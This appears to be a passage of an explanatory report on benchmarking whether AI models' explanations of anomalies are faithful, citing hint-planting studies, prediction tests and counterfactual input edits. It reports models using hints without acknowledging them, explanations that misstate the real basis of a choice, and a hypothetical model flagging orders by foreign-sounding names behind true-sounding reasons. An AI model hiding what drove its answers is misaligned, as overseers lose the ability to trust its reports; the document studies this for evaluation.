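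The labels are a bigger problem because they come from an older image-recognition program, not from later observations of the same objects. Most of the astronomers agreed with the label on four alerts, most chose a different class on another four, and there was no majority on the remaining seven. The 31% measures how often astronomers agree with the program when they have only a few small images and some measurements. When they disagree, the astronomers may be wrong, the program may be wrong, or the images may not contain the answer, and the same doubt applies to the models' scores.

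If engineers rate the shop's explanations, the builder should also count how many of the highly rated ones name the wrong cause. Suppose the engineers give a 4 or 5 to 80 of 100 explanations of injected faults, and 12 of those 80 name the wrong fault. Then 85% of the highly rated explanations name the right fault, which is much more useful than the average rating.

### Right explanations can come after the decision

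Suppose an engineer tells a model that the payment certificate expired and asks it to explain the outage from the logs. The model will cite the failed calls and the certificate error, perhaps in the same words it would have used if it had found the problem itself. Comparing its explanation with the reference explanation can't show whether the model found the cause or was told it.

To find out what influenced a model, researchers plant a hint and look for traces of it:

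1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether its written reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended heavily on the kind of hint.

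| The hint claims that the answer comes from | Reasoning that acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier reply | 35.5% |
| A professor | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's key | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. A second grading method put the overall rate at 82.6%, and for one Qwen model the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints here but 39% in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% in the earlier experiment.

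For an explanation benchmark, the difference between a model's reasoning and its final answer may matter more. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suspects that models suppress admissions of the hint's influence, but nobody had asked them to list their influences, and a short final answer leaves out many things. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that grades only the final explanation grades the text less likely to contain such an admission.

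A file name such as cert_expiry_07 hints at the right answer, so the model's score goes up and nobody has a reason to look into it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore plants hints to right answers as well as wrong ones. A model can also easily use a file name without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all 11 models tested sometimes used simple hints without acknowledging them, though models mostly wrote about hints that took work to decode.

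Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. In their tests of small models, the usual criterion marked at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. But in many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, so some of that reasoning had mattered. They also drew many explanations for the same question. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, but more attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints in the metadata.

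An incomplete explanation is different from a false one. For example, an engineer who blames the certificate because of the log may not mention having seen a similar outage last month. But someone who reads only one explanation gains little if one of 15 others would have mentioned the hint.

### Does the explanation help predict the model?

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark built on this idea. GPT-4 received ten similar yes-or-no questions with a model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answer to a new question. On average, none of the four kinds of explanation tested improved the predictions over showing the answers alone, though the two models being explained were small even for 2023.

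Later results are better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

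gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for instance, the gain is 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men.

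Anomaly benchmarks are a poor setting for this test because, as Mills and colleagues point out, a text can help predict a model's answers without containing anything about the model. A calculus textbook, for example, helps predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus questions right. Similarly, a true account of the certificate outage helps predict the answers of a model that is usually right about outages. *ALMANACS* avoids the problem by asking only questions without an objective answer. The shop's builder could instead calculate the gain separately for cases the model gets wrong, where knowing the true cause doesn't help predict its answers.

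In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and judge models predict a model's answers, but the questions were factual, which limits what we can learn from this result. A more informative result is that explanations written after the model had answered helped judge models slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. An explanation can therefore be useful for prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer.

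Researchers disagree about whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider can't learn. Mayne and colleagues think they do, because a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct.

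### Changing the evidence that an explanation cites

Builders can also test an explanation by changing the input. Karvonen and colleagues did this for a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, which misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. The proposed explanation was that the names of two settings, "max" and "min", had misled it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b". An investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost $1 to $2.

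Suppose the model names the certificate as the cause of the web shop's anomaly and cites the error in the payment log. The builder changes one thing at a time and runs each version 30 times. The numbers are invented.

| Change to the input | Runs that answer "expired certificate" |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Delete a log line that the model did not cite | 27 |
| Delete the certificate error | 25 |
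| Replace it with a "disk full" error | 4 |
| Keep the line but say that the certificate is valid until next year | 24 |

Replacing the cited log line changes the answer in most runs, so the model does use it. Deleting the line has almost no effect, but the failed calls are still in the trace, and a model that had relied on the line can make a good guess from those. Judging by the last row, the model apparently reacts to the word "certificate" without checking the date, although its explanation says that the certificate had expired.

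If no change to the cited evidence affects the answer, the model may have settled on its answer without that evidence, the input may contain other evidence for the same answer, or there may have been too few runs to detect a small effect. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, deleted the words in news articles that best indicated the topic. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 85.4% when Patil deleted random words. A news article has plenty of other clues to its topic, and a simple statistical program, not DeepSeek, chose the words, so this result is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's explanations were faithful.

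Testing a model by deleting its written reasoning has the same problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out that the deletion should have little effect when the model can already solve the problem. The test is therefore weakest on easy cases, where explanation scores are likely to be highest.

### New kinds of anomaly

Suppose the shop's benchmark covers 20 kinds of fault and the model can explain all of them. The model could still fail on 14% of the kinds the shop will ever meet, because a model with that failure rate would explain all of 20 randomly chosen kinds about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The failure rate could be higher still, because the builder didn't choose the kinds at random but picked faults that are easy to inject. Adding more cases of the same 20 kinds doesn't show how the model would do on other kinds.

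*AstroAlertBench* shows how leaving one class out of a benchmark can hide a model's weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 80% of the supernovae correctly but at most 1% of the asteroids. Without the asteroids, the model's score would have risen from 42% to about 52%, and the benchmark would not have revealed this weakness. Stoppa and colleagues warn of a similar risk in their own method, because 15 worked examples may not represent every kind of event and could make Gemini favour some classes.

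Faults that are new to a model are hard to find, because it has read about most common ones, but the builder can invent one. For example, the builder could add a loyalty-points service to the test copy of the shop. The service blocks a payment whenever a customer's balance is negative, and only the shop's own documentation describes this rule. A bug then makes thousands of balances negative. No outage report on the web describes this, so the model has to work out the cause from the documentation and the logs.

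Real outages can also have several causes at once. Suppose a new release removes the card option from the checkout page at 14:00, just as the certificate expires. Either fault alone would block every customer except those who pay by invoice. An engineer who renews the certificate will see no recovery and may wrongly decide that the certificate was harmless. A model should name both faults and say that repairing only one won't be enough. If the reference label lists only the certificate, a model that names the certificate but misses the release still gets full marks.

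A builder can test whether a model can explain faults that occur together by combining faults it already explains separately. If it explains each of two faults 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it should explain both in about 81% of the combined cases. If it explains both in only 50%, it has trouble with the combination itself.

Sometimes the data fit more than one cause, and the right response is to say so. In Claude Opus 4.7's explanation of the asteroid alert, the main alternative was a supernova in a galaxy too faint to see. Another image taken later that night might have distinguished the two, because asteroids move. The astronomers could answer "Don't Know", but the models had to pick a class even if their explanations described the evidence as ambiguous.

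No configuration got more than 8% of the active galactic nuclei right, and nearly all the wrong answers were "variable star". Both kinds of object change in brightness, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding brightness measurements over time. If the images can't separate the two, a better answer than either class would be to name both and say that repeated measurements would decide between them. The benchmark counts that answer as wrong, which may have lowered the models' scores.

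Asking models for alternatives may also produce better text. On the asteroid alert, an astronomer marked 44% of what the models wrote about alternatives as fully correct, compared with 23% of their arguments for the class they chose. The astronomer marked about 21% of each as flawed.

To reward honest uncertainty, a builder can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "cannot be determined" and −k for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

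p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. The instructions have to state this rule, because otherwise the model can't account for the penalty. When the data fit several causes, the full point should go to an answer that lists them and names the observation that would decide between them. For the shop, such an answer could be "an expired certificate or an expired domain, and the payment log would show which".

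### When a correct explanation is enough

One could reply that engineers don't need to know whether the model investigated or guessed that the certificate had expired, because they can look up the expiry date in a minute either way. People accept a mathematical proof on the same basis, without asking how its author thought of it.

This is a good argument if somebody checks the important claims every time, checking takes much less work than finding the cause from scratch, the engineer can check the claims without relying on the model, and the explanation is used only to repair this outage. In that case, an unsupported answer that happens to be correct does no harm.

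The argument fails if the shop wants to let the model repair outages unsupervised at night, because the manager then needs faithful explanations to predict what the model will do next. Karvonen and colleagues similarly argue that explanations of a model's behaviour are most valuable where no other method can check them. In those cases, a record of true explanations gives little reassurance, because nobody can tell when the explanations stop being true.

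Checking whether each explanation is true can also miss what is wrong with a decision. Suppose the shop uses the model to flag suspicious orders, and its explanation for one flag is that the amount is five times what the customer usually spends. That is true and easy to check. But hundreds of other customers placed equally unusual orders, and the model flagged mainly those with foreign-sounding names. Every explanation would be true, but the flagged customers would still have good reason to complain. The shop could discover the problem by resubmitting the same orders under different names.
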